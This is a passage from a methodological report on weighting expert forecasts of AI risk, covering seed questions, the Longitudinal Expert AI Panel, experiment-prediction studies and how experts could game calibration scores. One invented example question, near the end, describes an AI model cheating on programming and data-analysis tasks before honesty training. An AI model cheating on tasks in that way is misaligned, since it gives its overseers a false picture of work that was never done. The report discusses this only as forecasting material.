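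The results give far less support for turning benchmark scores into finely graded weights. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 had almost the same record on the benchmarks. Yet when asked how many ransomware groups would be active if attackers had the most capable AI in the study, GPT-5.1's panel gave a median of 27 and Opus's gave 175. The human median was 30. Benchmark seeds would have given the two models similar weights, which wouldn't have shown which estimate to believe. Their reasons didn't help either, since both cited the same limits on attackers, such as law enforcement and a crowded market.

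No humans took the benchmark test, so the study can't show whether people who do well on it are better at estimating risk. It can't show this for the models either, because nobody knows the true risks. Agreement with human panels is a weak substitute when those panels disagree with one another. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) call the accuracy of such model panels a key unresolved problem. They also think benchmarks are better at showing that a capability exists than at showing how likely anyone is to use it or how much harm would follow.

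The test's design is still worth borrowing. An analyst can show human experts a table of results with one entry missing and ask for their percentiles for that entry. This gives everyone the same background, so the question tests judgment more than memory. On CyberGym, the panels made their largest errors when the hidden agent was better than every agent they could see, because they had to extrapolate beyond the table instead of filling a gap in it. Nearly all forecasts about future AI require this kind of extrapolation, so the analyst should usually hide the newest and strongest system.

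## Using questions that resolve months after the elicitation

A prospective seed requires the expert to make a real forecast because the answer doesn't exist yet, whereas hiding the newest system from a table of results only imitates a forecast. Nobody can look up or half remember the answer, and the expert has to extrapolate, as the target question also requires. These are good reasons to put prospective domain seeds first, as Hanea and Nane do.

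Experts can still get help from AI on these questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An expert who pastes every seed question into a bot may receive a weight that reflects the bot's skill rather than their own, so the analyst should allow bots for both the seed and target questions, or for neither.

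The main drawback is delay. If the seed questions take four months to resolve, the weights aren't available until then. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, some questions from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament won't resolve until 2030. But a decision doesn't always depend on the weights. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the two weightings considered earlier gave about 10% and about 2%. A government that would pay for a safeguard at any risk above 1% could act at once, since both figures exceed its threshold, while one with a threshold of 5% would have a reason to wait.

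### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

A standing panel avoids much of the delay, because questions from its early surveys resolve while it is answering later ones. The Forecasting Research Institute started one for AI in June 2025. At its public launch that November, the panel had 339 experts, of whom 119 worked in policy, 76 in computer science, 76 in industry and 68 in economics (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Employees of the top AI labs made up 18% of the experts invited but only 8% of those who responded.

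The panel gets five or six questions a month for at least three years. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year and can win prizes for accuracy. Basic pay for 339 experts would be about $678,000 a year if nobody missed a survey. For most quantities, the experts give 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The classical model's formulas still work with these, using an expected share of 25% for each of the four intervals. But the answers give little evidence of whether an expert's estimates of extreme outcomes are sensible, which is a serious drawback for a panel concerned with catastrophes.

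The earliest questions closed at the end of 2025. Todd (2026), one of the panelists, compares forecasts with outcomes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that experts also underestimated it, but by less. The table combines his figures with those from Murphy and colleagues and from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers the panel's survey of November and December 2025.

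| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | Median expert: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems | Median expert: 14% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work that AI assists | Most panelists: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

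All four forecasts were too low, but they count as little more than one error because they all underestimated the speed of progress. Todd also chose his examples for an essay about underestimation, and he notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment by now. In his own five formal forecasts, three outcomes fell inside his ranges and two were higher. If he used the panel's usual 25th to 75th percentile ranges, three out of five is about what good calibration would produce.

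A separate survey of forecasts for the end of 2025 looks less one-sided. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the outcome was 40.7%, though the median for the hacking benchmark Cybench was 62% and the outcome was 82%. So it would be premature to give experts more weight than superforecasters on AI based on the panel's first-year results, since the ranking of the groups may mostly reflect which started out more optimistic about AI.

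### A six-month cycle

An analyst with a single panel and a deadline can do the same on a smaller scale. Suppose the target is again the share of freelance projects that AI agents will complete by the end of 2028, and a ministry wants an estimate by the summer of 2027.

| Dates (2027) | What the analyst does |
|---|---|
| 4–22 January | Drafts about 40 seeds with resolution rules, tries them on outsiders and keeps 20 |
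| 25 January–5 February | Asks the experts for percentiles on all 20 seeds and the target, in one session |
| 12 February | Publishes the equal-weighted answer, marked provisional, along with the scoring formula |
| 1 March–31 May | Records each realisation on its due date and saves a copy of the source |
| 1–11 June | Lets experts challenge the realisations, with a referee to decide |
| 14–25 June | Asks the target question again |
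| 2 July | Publishes the final weights and the weighted answer |

The analyst does most of the work in January, when drafting and testing the questions. A seed question might read: "What is the highest success rate that the Center for AI Safety will have published for any agent on the Remote Labor Index by noon UTC on 14 May?" The resolution rule should cover what counts if the page is down and what happens if the organisers change the set of projects. To test a draft, the analyst can move its date into the past and ask two outsiders to find the answer separately. If their answers differ, the question needs rewriting. Murphy and colleagues, an experienced team, still had to drop a question about AI in school lessons because so many panelists had misread it.

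For choosing among the drafts, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, offer a measure called the evidence ratio. Forecasters estimate the probability of a distant outcome $X$ twice, once assuming that an early event $A$ happens and once assuming that it doesn't ($A'$). Leaving out a small constant in the denominator, the ratio is

$$\frac{\left|\,\text{mean}\,p(X \mid A) - \text{mean}\,p(X \mid A')\,\right|}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\text{SD}\,p(X \mid A) + \text{SD}\,p(X \mid A')\right]}.$$

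If the averages are 12% and 4%, with standard deviations of 3 and 1 points, the ratio is 4. The ratio should be close to zero for an unrelated event, such as the Red Sox winning the World Series. A high ratio means the forecasters see a connection between the seed and the target, but it doesn't prove that forecasting them requires the same skill.

The seed question's result will also be new evidence about the target question. If agents do far better by May than anyone expected, the target answers from January will be out of date, and no weighting of the experts can correct them. That is why the schedule has experts answer the target question a second time. The analyst should withhold the scores until the new answers are in. Experts can roughly work out their own scores, but seeing everyone's would show them whom to copy.

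Publishing the formula in February, including the cut-off, stops the analyst from choosing it in July to suit a preferred result.

### Cancelled questions, disputes and dropouts

Some seed questions will be cancelled without an answer. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that Metaculus, a forecasting platform where people write the questions, has historically cancelled about 8% of them. At that rate, and if cancellations are independent, an analyst who starts with 20 questions has about a 93% chance of keeping at least 17. The simplest rule is to drop a cancelled question for every expert.

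With AI, though, cancellation is often related to the answer. Organisers tend to retire a benchmark when models have nearly solved it. If the analyst drops every retired benchmark, the surviving seeds will come disproportionately from areas where progress was slow, and the experts who expected slow progress will gain weight. It is better to use the last published score as a minimum. If that score is above an expert's 95th percentile, the analyst knows which interval the realisation belongs in without knowing its exact value. The question stays in only if the minimum determines the interval for every expert; otherwise the analyst should report the weights with and without the question.

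Disputes over a result need a cutoff date, because sources sometimes revise their figures. Epoch AI first gave 66.3% as the 2025 result on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, and later changed it to 72.6%. For an expert whose 95th percentile was 70%, the revision turned a hit into a miss. Under the schedule above, the figure that stands on 11 June would count, even if the source corrects it in August. The referee shouldn't see the experts' answers, because they would show who gains from each ruling.

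Dropouts are a bigger problem for monthly panels than for this design. The number of experts completing the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's surveys fell by 23% between the first and second surveys, then by 4% between the second and third. This design asks all the seeds in one session, so anyone who answers the target in February also gets a score. If someone doesn't return in June, the analyst can report the result with and without their February answer to the target.

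If the analyst spreads the seeds over several sessions, an expert can get a higher score by leaving early. Suppose two experts' ranges each contain the true value 60% of the time, with misses split evenly between the two sides. The expert who answers all 20 seeds gets a calibration score of about 0.006, while the one who quits after ten gets about 0.10, because fewer answers provide less evidence of poor calibration. To compare them fairly, the analyst can keep each expert's own shares of hits and misses but set the number of seeds in the formula, for everyone, to the smallest number that any expert answered.

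### When events overtake the target

The target question may go out of date before the seed questions resolve. In the survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) to reach 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score almost as soon as the survey closed. The median expert in Murphy and colleagues' study gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by 2040. Todd reports that AI solved one in September 2026.

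If that happens to a target question, the analyst should say so and stop calculating weights for it. The question can then serve as a good seed question for whatever the panel considers next, but its resolution rule has to define what counts as an answer. Todd notes that formal validation of the September proof could take several years, so a question that required validation could stay open long after everyone agreed on the answer.

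A question is less likely to become useless if it covers several levels or dates. If a panel gives probabilities that agents will complete 25%, 50% and 75% of freelance projects, the last two forecasts are still useful after agents pass 25%.

### Getting enough questions

Writing 40 questions with careful rules is slow, and language models can now do much of it. Bosse and colleagues at FutureSearch built a system that turned 2,500 news articles and company revenue forecasts into 14,073 draft questions in the autumn of 2025. One AI agent with web access proposed rough questions, and another added resolution criteria. Other agents then graded each question on quality, ambiguity and whether a machine could resolve it. Only questions with the top grade on all three were kept. After duplicates were removed, 1,499 remained, about one in nine of the drafts.

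The questions closed between mid-October and the end of December, and a group of AI agents resolved them in January 2026. The agents cancelled five (0.3%), which was too few. An expert forecaster checked a random 100 and found three that should have been cancelled, of which the agents had cancelled one. A US government shutdown had stopped the data for one question, and the sources named in the other two didn't publish the required figures. From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 3.9% of the questions needed cancelling. That is lower than Metaculus's 8%, but the 95% interval is 1.1% to 8.4%, so the two rates could be the same.

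Other checks were mixed. Outside forecasters rated 149 of the questions and accepted about 75%. They called 17% trivial or uninteresting and 8% ambiguous or otherwise flawed. The questions did separate stronger forecasters from weaker ones, at least among AI models. Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134, and the older, smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.179. A forecaster who always answered 29%, the share of questions that resolved yes, would have scored about 0.21.

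An analyst would have to adapt the system to produce questions about AI. Its questions were all yes/no, and Bosse and colleagues identified 12 topics among them, none of which was AI. The system might work just as well if given system cards and company filings and asked for questions with numerical answers, but its error rates may not carry over.

A person should still resolve the seed questions. The automatic resolver got about 5% wrong, or roughly one in a set of 20, which is enough to shift the weights. The expert forecaster took 13 minutes per question on average, so resolving 20 would take about four hours, compared with more than 300 for all 1,499.

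### Scoring experts on predictions of one another

For questions that won't resolve within any useful time, Karger and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring. The organiser randomly divides forecasters with records of high accuracy into teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. If one team's median forecast for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 is 3% and someone on the other team predicted that this median would be 4%, that person can learn the next day that they were one percentage point off.

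The hope is that the best way to predict careful forecasters is to think carefully about the question itself. This only works if teams can't collude and have no easy shortcut, such as repeating a well-known published figure. Karger and colleagues cite earlier work in which forecasters who predicted one another were often as accurate about real events as those who predicted the events directly.

This supports using reciprocal scoring to motivate good forecasts without waiting for outcomes, but not using the scores to weight experts. The method starts with people who have already proved accurate, and the purpose of seed questions on an AI panel is to identify them.

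Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts for *Futures with Digital Minds* about digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median expert gave a 20% chance that someone would create one by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050. There is no agreed test for subjective experience, so waiting until 2030 may not show whether the forecasts for that year were right. Participants also predicted their peers' forecasts about the timing and about how many people would come to believe in digital minds.

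Suppose one participant puts the chance of an event by 2030 at 2% but correctly predicts that the median will be 20%. Another puts it at 20% and assumes everyone else does too. Both get perfect scores for predicting their peers, so the scores don't help in choosing between their estimates.

The scores also depend on who takes part. Caviola and Saad recruited largely through digital minds research groups, academic networks and AI policy organisations, and they warn that their sample probably has too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. Someone from that community should find its median easy to predict, while an equally thoughtful neuroscientist from outside it might find this harder.

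Even agreement between separate groups is weak evidence. Caviola and Saad mention a larger survey in which AI researchers and the US public also gave 2050 as the year by which the chance reaches 50%. Perhaps all three groups are right, but they may have absorbed the same ideas or just like round numbers. If each forecast is the truth plus a shared error and a personal one, taking the median removes most of the personal errors but not the shared one. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that teams may converge on a shared misconception. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a panelist who exactly predicted the expert median of 14% would still have been wrong about the models' performance.

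Readers can also mistake a forecast of opinions for a forecast of events. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked its members whether the average panelist will say, in 2030, that AI progress has been slow, moderate or rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers found an error in how it had presented a question of this kind.

Peer predictions take little extra effort to collect alongside prospective seeds, and Karger and colleagues would test them this way. In the six-month cycle, the analyst could ask each expert in January to predict the panel's median on every seed as well as give their own percentiles. By July each expert would have one score for predicting the panel's medians and another for predicting the outcomes. If the two scores were closely related across several panels, the analyst would have some reason to let peer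 scores influence the provisional result in February.

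## Asking researchers to predict experimental results

An analyst who can't wait months for seeds to resolve can use other people's experiments that are nearly finished or finished but unpublished. Evaluators and university teams usually have some results that only a few people have seen. If the result exists, the seed is retrospective and the analyst can score it the same day. If the experiment is still running, the seed is prospective, but the wait is often short.

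Extending a trend also helps less with these seed questions. To predict how much an AI model will help a beginner, an expert has to judge what the beginner would have managed alone and where the model's advice will fail. Trials with a control group therefore suit the targets about extra harm discussed earlier.

### Economists predict a typing experiment

The best-documented case is from outside AI. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) had nearly 10,000 online workers alternately press the "a" and "b" keys for ten minutes, scoring a point for each alternation, under 18 incentives. Some earned a few cents per 100 points, for example, while others earned money for a charity. The researchers showed 208 academic experts the results for three of the incentives and asked them to predict the average score for each of the other 15.

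Individual experts' forecasts were off by an average of 169 points, or about 9% of a typical score. The average of all 208 forecasts was off by only 93 points and beat 96% of the individual experts. Averaging the forecasts of five randomly chosen experts achieved much of this gain, with an error of 114 points.

Academic rank, citations, field and experience with the online platform did not predict how accurate experts' forecasts were. If anything, full professors did slightly worse than assistant professors, and the least-cited experts did best. Experts who had published on the topic behind an incentive were no better at predicting its effect. The experts had expected the 15 most-cited among them to do better than the rest, but those 15 did worse.

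Past accuracy was more useful, though mainly outside the expert group. DellaVigna and Pope tested whether accuracy in forecasting the effect of one incentive predicted accuracy on the others. Online workers who were 100 points closer on the test question tended to be about 31 points closer on the others, compared with only about 10 points for experts. DellaVigna and Pope also used this test, together with measures such as effort and confidence, to pick the most promising fifth of the students and of the experts. The selected students beat the experts, but the selected experts did no better than the experts as a whole.

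That is a warning for anyone weighting a panel of similar specialists, because there may not be much skill to find. The result isn't decisive, since the selection relied on single guesses on one test question, whereas the classical model scores ranges on ten or more questions.

A much larger collection of forecasts suggests that skill at predicting experiments does carry over from one study to another. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) draws on 53,298 forecasts for 100 projects, 66 of which had results, and found a substantial correlation between forecasters' accuracy on different studies. Forecasters overestimated the effects on average. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the study's field again made no difference. Confident forecasters were less accurate, whereas in the typing experiment they had been more accurate, so an analyst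 shouldn't use confidence as a substitute for a score.

### A trial of AI coding tools

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known AI trial of this kind, run by the research group METR. Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks in software they had worked on for an average of five years, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI use. The team described the design to 34 economics experts and 54 machine learning experts, and paid them according to how accurately they predicted the result.

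The economists predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 39%, the machine learning experts predicted 38%, and the developers predicted 24%. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. Even afterwards, the developers believed AI had cut their time by 20%. METR (2025) considered people's inability to estimate the speed-up a more robust lesson than the slowdown itself.

The trial would have made a good seed question, but only with careful wording. The experts gave single guesses, so nobody can score their calibration. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so even someone who knew the true effect would have needed a 90% range for the measured result extending about 15 points either side of it. The question would also have had to specify which estimate to use. The simple ratio of average times gave a 34% slowdown, which fell to 19% after Becker and colleagues adjusted for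 task difficulty. An expert whose 95th percentile was 25% would have been right only on the adjusted figure.

In August 2025, METR (2026) began repeating the trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). But some developers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who joined held back tasks for the same reason. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger and calls its data an unreliable signal.

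If an analyst had used the new developers' result as a seed question, they would have given less weight to an expert who correctly judged that the tools were saving a lot of time, and more to one who thought the tools barely helped. The result was precise enough to score, but by then it no longer measured how much time the tools saved.

Surveys can't replace experimental results. In one that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. METR tentatively doubts the size of these figures. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong people's earlier estimates had been.

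### Two studies of biological risk

For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the risk that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting lab work. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025.

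The answer may have been available even earlier. *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that when SecureBio tested the models, it found they had begun to surpass experts a year before. Part of what the panel treated as a forecast about the 2030s was therefore close to a question about an experiment nobody had yet run. An analyst who knew the test was coming could have asked for percentiles of the current models' scores and had a seed within months.

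The institute did almost exactly this in a follow-up. Active Site, a nonprofit, was running a trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology, and approached the institute before the results were in. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three core tasks, with either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results.

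| Share of novices completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between the other two groups'. The virologists knew the work best but made the least accurate predictions, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. The groups were small, though, and their ranking held in just over 75% of resamples of the data.

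The result was also noisy, since the percentages correspond to only five successes among 76 people and four among 77. If the true success rate with AI were 5%, a group of 77 would have between one and seven successes about nine times in ten. The trial can therefore show that a forecast of 40% was badly wrong, but not whether 5% or 8% was the better forecast.

The errors in these studies ran in opposite directions. Experts expected AI to take years longer than it did to match virologists on a written test, then expected it to help novices in the laboratory far more than it did. The coding forecasts also overestimated practical help, while forecasts of benchmark scores have mostly been too low. Someone who is simply bullish about AI will tend to do well on benchmark seeds and badly on trials like these. Using both kinds lets an analyst distinguish bullish experts from those who understand where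 test performance turns into practical help. It also makes a single surprise about the speed of progress less likely to decide all the scores.

### Predicting the results of AI research

Researchers have also tested whether people and language models can tell which AI research ideas will work. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked 25 specialists in language processing which idea in each pair, drawn from their own areas, had scored better on a set of benchmarks. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) gave models a similar task. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models predict how much a proposed change would raise or lower a program's score.

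| Forecaster | Task | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 25 specialists, majority vote of five per pair (Wen) | Better of two ideas, 45 pairs | 48.9% |
| GPT-4.1, trained on past results (Wen) | The same 45 pairs | 64.4% |
| GPT-5 (Mule) | Better of two ideas | 61.1% |
| Small model trained on past results (Mule) | The same pairs as GPT-5 | 77.1% |
| Kimi K3, the weakest of five models (Bansal) | Whether a change helps or hurts | 69% |
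| Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of five (Bansal) | The same changes | 82% |

Guessing would get about half right. The three sets of questions differ in difficulty, so only rows from the same study are comparable.

The specialists' score of 49% is weak evidence that they predict poorly, because the test had only 45 pairs and Wen and colleagues had chosen hard ones. With that many pairs, a true accuracy of 60% could easily produce a score of 49%. The specialists may also have had little information to base their predictions on, since each agreed with the majority on their pair 75% of the time, compared with 69% if all five had tossed coins. The trained model did nearly as well (63.6%) on a set of ideas whose results had never appeared online, so it was not just remembering published papers.

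Predicting the size of an effect is harder than predicting its direction. In the test by Bansal and colleagues, the best model explained only about half of the variation in outcomes, and all five models underestimated large changes. Seed questions in the classical model are about sizes, so a panel that can predict which of two options will do better may still give poor ranges.

A benchmark of research skill offers a good way to judge such forecasts. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 machine learning experiments and compared their errors with two reference points. The first was the error from naively forecasting that each experiment would score the same as the one before it, which was 0.61 on the paper's scale. The second was an estimate of the error that would remain even with perfect understanding, because identical experiments give slightly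 different results. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated this error at 0.21 by rerunning 24 experiments nine times each. The best models have closed about half the gap between the two. If the two errors are close together for a proposed seed question, skill can't make much difference and the question isn't worth using.

Calibration questions can be hard to answer, as long as experts know how unpredictable the results are. *SciPredict* (2026) covered 405 questions about experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Human experts got only about 20% right, but their accuracy rose from about 5% on results they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered predictable. AI models' accuracy stayed near 20% however confident they were. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), however, found that confidence was informative about accuracy for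 both people and models.

Website tests gave the opposite result. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), 15 experts predicted the outcomes of experiments in which visitors see different versions of a page. They were right 48.5% of the time, and 49.3% when they felt confident. They agreed so often that they were equivalent to about 1.8 independent experts. Such a panel would look authoritative but predict poorly, which is a good reason to include some seed questions whose answers contradict the field's common wisdom.

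### Obtaining results before publication

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that AI forecasting lacks resolved forecasts for calibration. Asking experts to predict unpublished experimental results could supply some, and researchers in other fields already collect such predictions. The Social Science Prediction Platform, for example, has collected 76,313 predictions about 150 studies.

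The analyst should first approach an evaluator or laboratory that expects results within a few months, and agree an embargo in writing. The agreement should name the people who may see the result, set the date on which the analyst will receive it, and commit the laboratory to releasing it whatever it is. Without that commitment, a company could withhold embarrassing results, and the remaining seed questions would favour experts who think well of its products. An outside evaluator has less reason to withhold results. Sarma and colleagues also want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

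The next step is to settle the measure before anyone sees the data. The gap between 19% and 34% in the coding trial shows why the question has to specify who took part, which outcome counts, and which statistical estimate the analyst will use. The question also needs a rule for a trial that breaks down, such as dropping the seed if more than a tenth of the participants refuse their assigned condition. The rules on late results and disputes can be the same as for other prospective seeds.

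Then the analyst publicly registers the question with a date but without the answer. DellaVigna and Pope's registry entry, *Expert Forecasts of Real-Effort Experiment* (2019), is a model for this. They also avoided seeing the full results until they had collected the forecasts. If a result already exists, the laboratory can leave a sealed copy with a third party so that nobody can change it after seeing the forecasts.

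Even the answer form can give away information about the results. In the typing study, a research assistant checked that the slider's limits were at least 200 points beyond every true score, so an expert who guessed this rule could have ruled out scores near either end. An empty text box is safer because it shows no limits.

Finally, the analyst excludes anyone who designed, ran, funded or reviewed the experiment, and asks the others whether they have heard anything about it. Wen and colleagues removed three answers from people who had already read about both ideas. For AI, this rule can exclude the staff of a leading laboratory, who may be the best-informed people available. The analyst can usually just exclude them from that seed and score them on the rest. Detecting people who don't admit what they know is a separate problem.

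### Two example questions

The figures in these two drafts are invented. Experts would answer with percentiles, as before.

| | Programming trial | Training experiment |
|---|---|---|
| What the expert reads | An evaluator gave 50 professional programmers 20 tasks each on software they had never seen. A coin flip decided, for each task, whether they could use AI agents. In a 2025 trial on familiar software, AI tools made tasks take 19% longer. | A model cheated on 24% of 500 programming tasks and 20% of 400 data analysis tasks. Its developer then trained it, on other programming tasks, to admit failure. Afterwards it cheated on 3% of the 500 programming tasks. |
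| Question | By what percentage did AI agents change the average time per task? | On what percentage of the 400 data analysis tasks did the model cheat after training? |
| What counts as the answer | The estimate named in the registered analysis plan, even if the published paper emphasises another | The share that two graders, who don't know which version they are grading, both mark as cheating |
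| People excluded | The evaluator's staff, the programmers and anyone who has read a draft | The developer's staff, the graders and anyone who has read a draft |

To predict the result of the programming trial, an expert has to weigh how much the agents have improved since 2025 and how much more they help on unfamiliar software. The evaluator sets the tasks, so programmers can't withhold the ones they would hate to do without the agents. If task times vary as much as they did in METR's trial, the result will have a 90% margin of error of roughly 8 points.

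The training experiment has no trend to extend, so the expert has to judge whether the model learned to be honest or only to stop cheating on programming tasks. Many forecasts about AI risk depend on how well safety training carries over to new situations, so this seed question tests a judgment that the target question also requires. The margin of error on its measured answer is only two or three points.

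### From the laboratory to society

An expert may predict laboratory results well but be poor at predicting events in society, where people choose whether to attack and others try to stop them. Accuracy carries over from one social science study to the next, but this doesn't answer the objection, because it is still accuracy about experiments.

The biology follow-up is one of the few studies to collect both kinds of forecast from the same people. Parry and colleagues scored everyone on 12 questions about the trial whose answers the researchers knew, and picked out the most accurate fifth, which consisted of ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. This group's median forecast for the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all 77 forecasters. (The definition here included outbreaks that cost $1 trillion as well as those that killed 100,000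 people.) The middle half of the accurate group's forecasts ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, so people who scored about equally well on the trial questions disagreed by a factor of more than 70 about the outbreak, and nobody knows yet whose forecast is closest.

The forecasters' answers also suggest that the risk of an outbreak depends on more than laboratory success. If a later trial found that AI raised novices' success rate from 5% to 25%, their median estimate of the risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold increase in laboratory success would only about double their estimate. When they learned the real result, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

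The objection therefore applies to using trial scores to weight a forecast of the whole event, but much less to using them for the part of the forecast that resembles the trial. For the earlier target of extra hospital shutdowns from cyberattacks, the analyst could ask separately for the number of serious attempts in a year and for the success rate with and without AI, and apply the trial-based weights only to the success rates. If the panel expects 200 attempts, and the weighted success rates are 3% with AI and 2% without, AI adds two shutdowns a year. That estimate leaves out any attackers who would not have tried without AI. The panel would have to estimate their number separately, and scores from a trial that recruits its own participants don't indicate which experts to trust on that number.

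## Guarding against looked-up answers and inside knowledge

A seed question tests judgment only if the expert doesn't already know the answer. Experts may have looked it up or asked an AI assistant during the session, or they may have seen it earlier in the news or in confidential work.

Looking up the answer to a retrospective seed is cheating, because the expert agreed to a test of judgment and a looked-up answer doesn't measure it. Researching a prospective seed is fine, because there is no answer to find yet. Remembering an answer isn't cheating either. An expert who recalls that Google announced 950 million Gemini users has followed the field, which may help on the target question. But a remembered answer doesn't show whether the expert sets sensible ranges when unsure, which is a flaw in the question.

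Confidential knowledge is harder to judge. An employee who has seen an unreleased model's test scores may answer the target question better as a result, so the knowledge is arguably expertise. It still spoils the comparison with other respondents, because they are estimating a number that the employee has read.

It helps to ask whether an expert's advantage on a calibration question would carry over to the target question. A search engine gives no advantage on the target, because no page contains the answer. Inside knowledge of the next model could be a large advantage if the target is six months away, but probably a small one if it is years away.

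### What looking up answers does to the weights

Suppose an honest expert answers ten seeds with counts of 1, 4, 4 and 1 in the four intervals and has an average information score of 1.0. Now suppose the expert looks up four of the answers, two from each middle interval, and enters them as medians with very narrow ranges. A true value equal to the median counts in the lower of the two middle intervals, so the counts become 1, 6, 2 and 1. If each looked-up answer has an information score of 4.75, the average over all ten rises to 2.5.

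| What the expert does | Counts | Calibration | Information | Weight before normalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers honestly | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| Looks up four, enters them as exact medians | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.395 | 2.5 | 0.99 |
| Looks up four, sets two medians just too high and two just too low | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 2.5 | 2.07 |
| Looks up all ten, enters them as exact medians | 0, 10, 0, 0 | 0.001 | 4.75 | 0.005 |
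| Looks up all ten, sets five medians just too high and five just too low | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 4.75 | 2.61 |

An information score of 4.75 requires a 90% range about 0.4 wide on a scale from 0 to 100. With ranges wider than about 1, the expert who enters four exact medians would get less weight by cheating. The classical model therefore gives some protection against clumsy cheating. It penalizes an expert who copies all ten answers, because all ten true values then fall in the second interval, where an accurate expert should have only 45% of them. But it doesn't protect against someone who knows how the scoring works and moves each median slightly.

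The damage is much greater when a poor expert cheats. In the first worked example, Expert B's narrow ranges gave counts of 3, 2, 2 and 3, and B got 0.4% of the weight against A's 99.6%. If B looks up four of the six misses, two at each end, and enters them as exact medians, B's counts also become 1, 6, 2 and 1. B's information score rises from 2.0 to 3.1, and the four searches give about 60% of the weight to an expert the seeds should have excluded.

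### Running the session

If any seeds are retrospective, Hanea and Nane want experts to answer them face to face with a facilitator, though a one-to-one video call will do. The experts can then finish the target questions alone, in their own time. Individual supervision is unnecessary only if all the seeds are prospective. An analyst with both kinds can use the call for the retrospective seeds and let experts answer the prospective ones on their own.

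Supervision matters more for questions about AI than for questions about most subjects. The answers to all eight questions drafted earlier are on public web pages, so an AI assistant with web search could probably find them within a minute or two. Meeting in person is safer than a video call, which doesn't show the expert's phone or second screen. On a call, the facilitator can ask experts to share their screen and to reason aloud before giving numbers. Someone who says "the same company's best model got 87.8%, and this one is probably weaker" is at least making an estimate, as the question asks.

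Experts often receive background papers to help them with the target questions, and Hanea and Nane warn that the exercise is invalid if those papers contain the answers to the seed questions. This mistake is easy to make with AI, because one launch page may report dozens of results. Before sending out any reading, the analyst should search it for the answer to every seed question.

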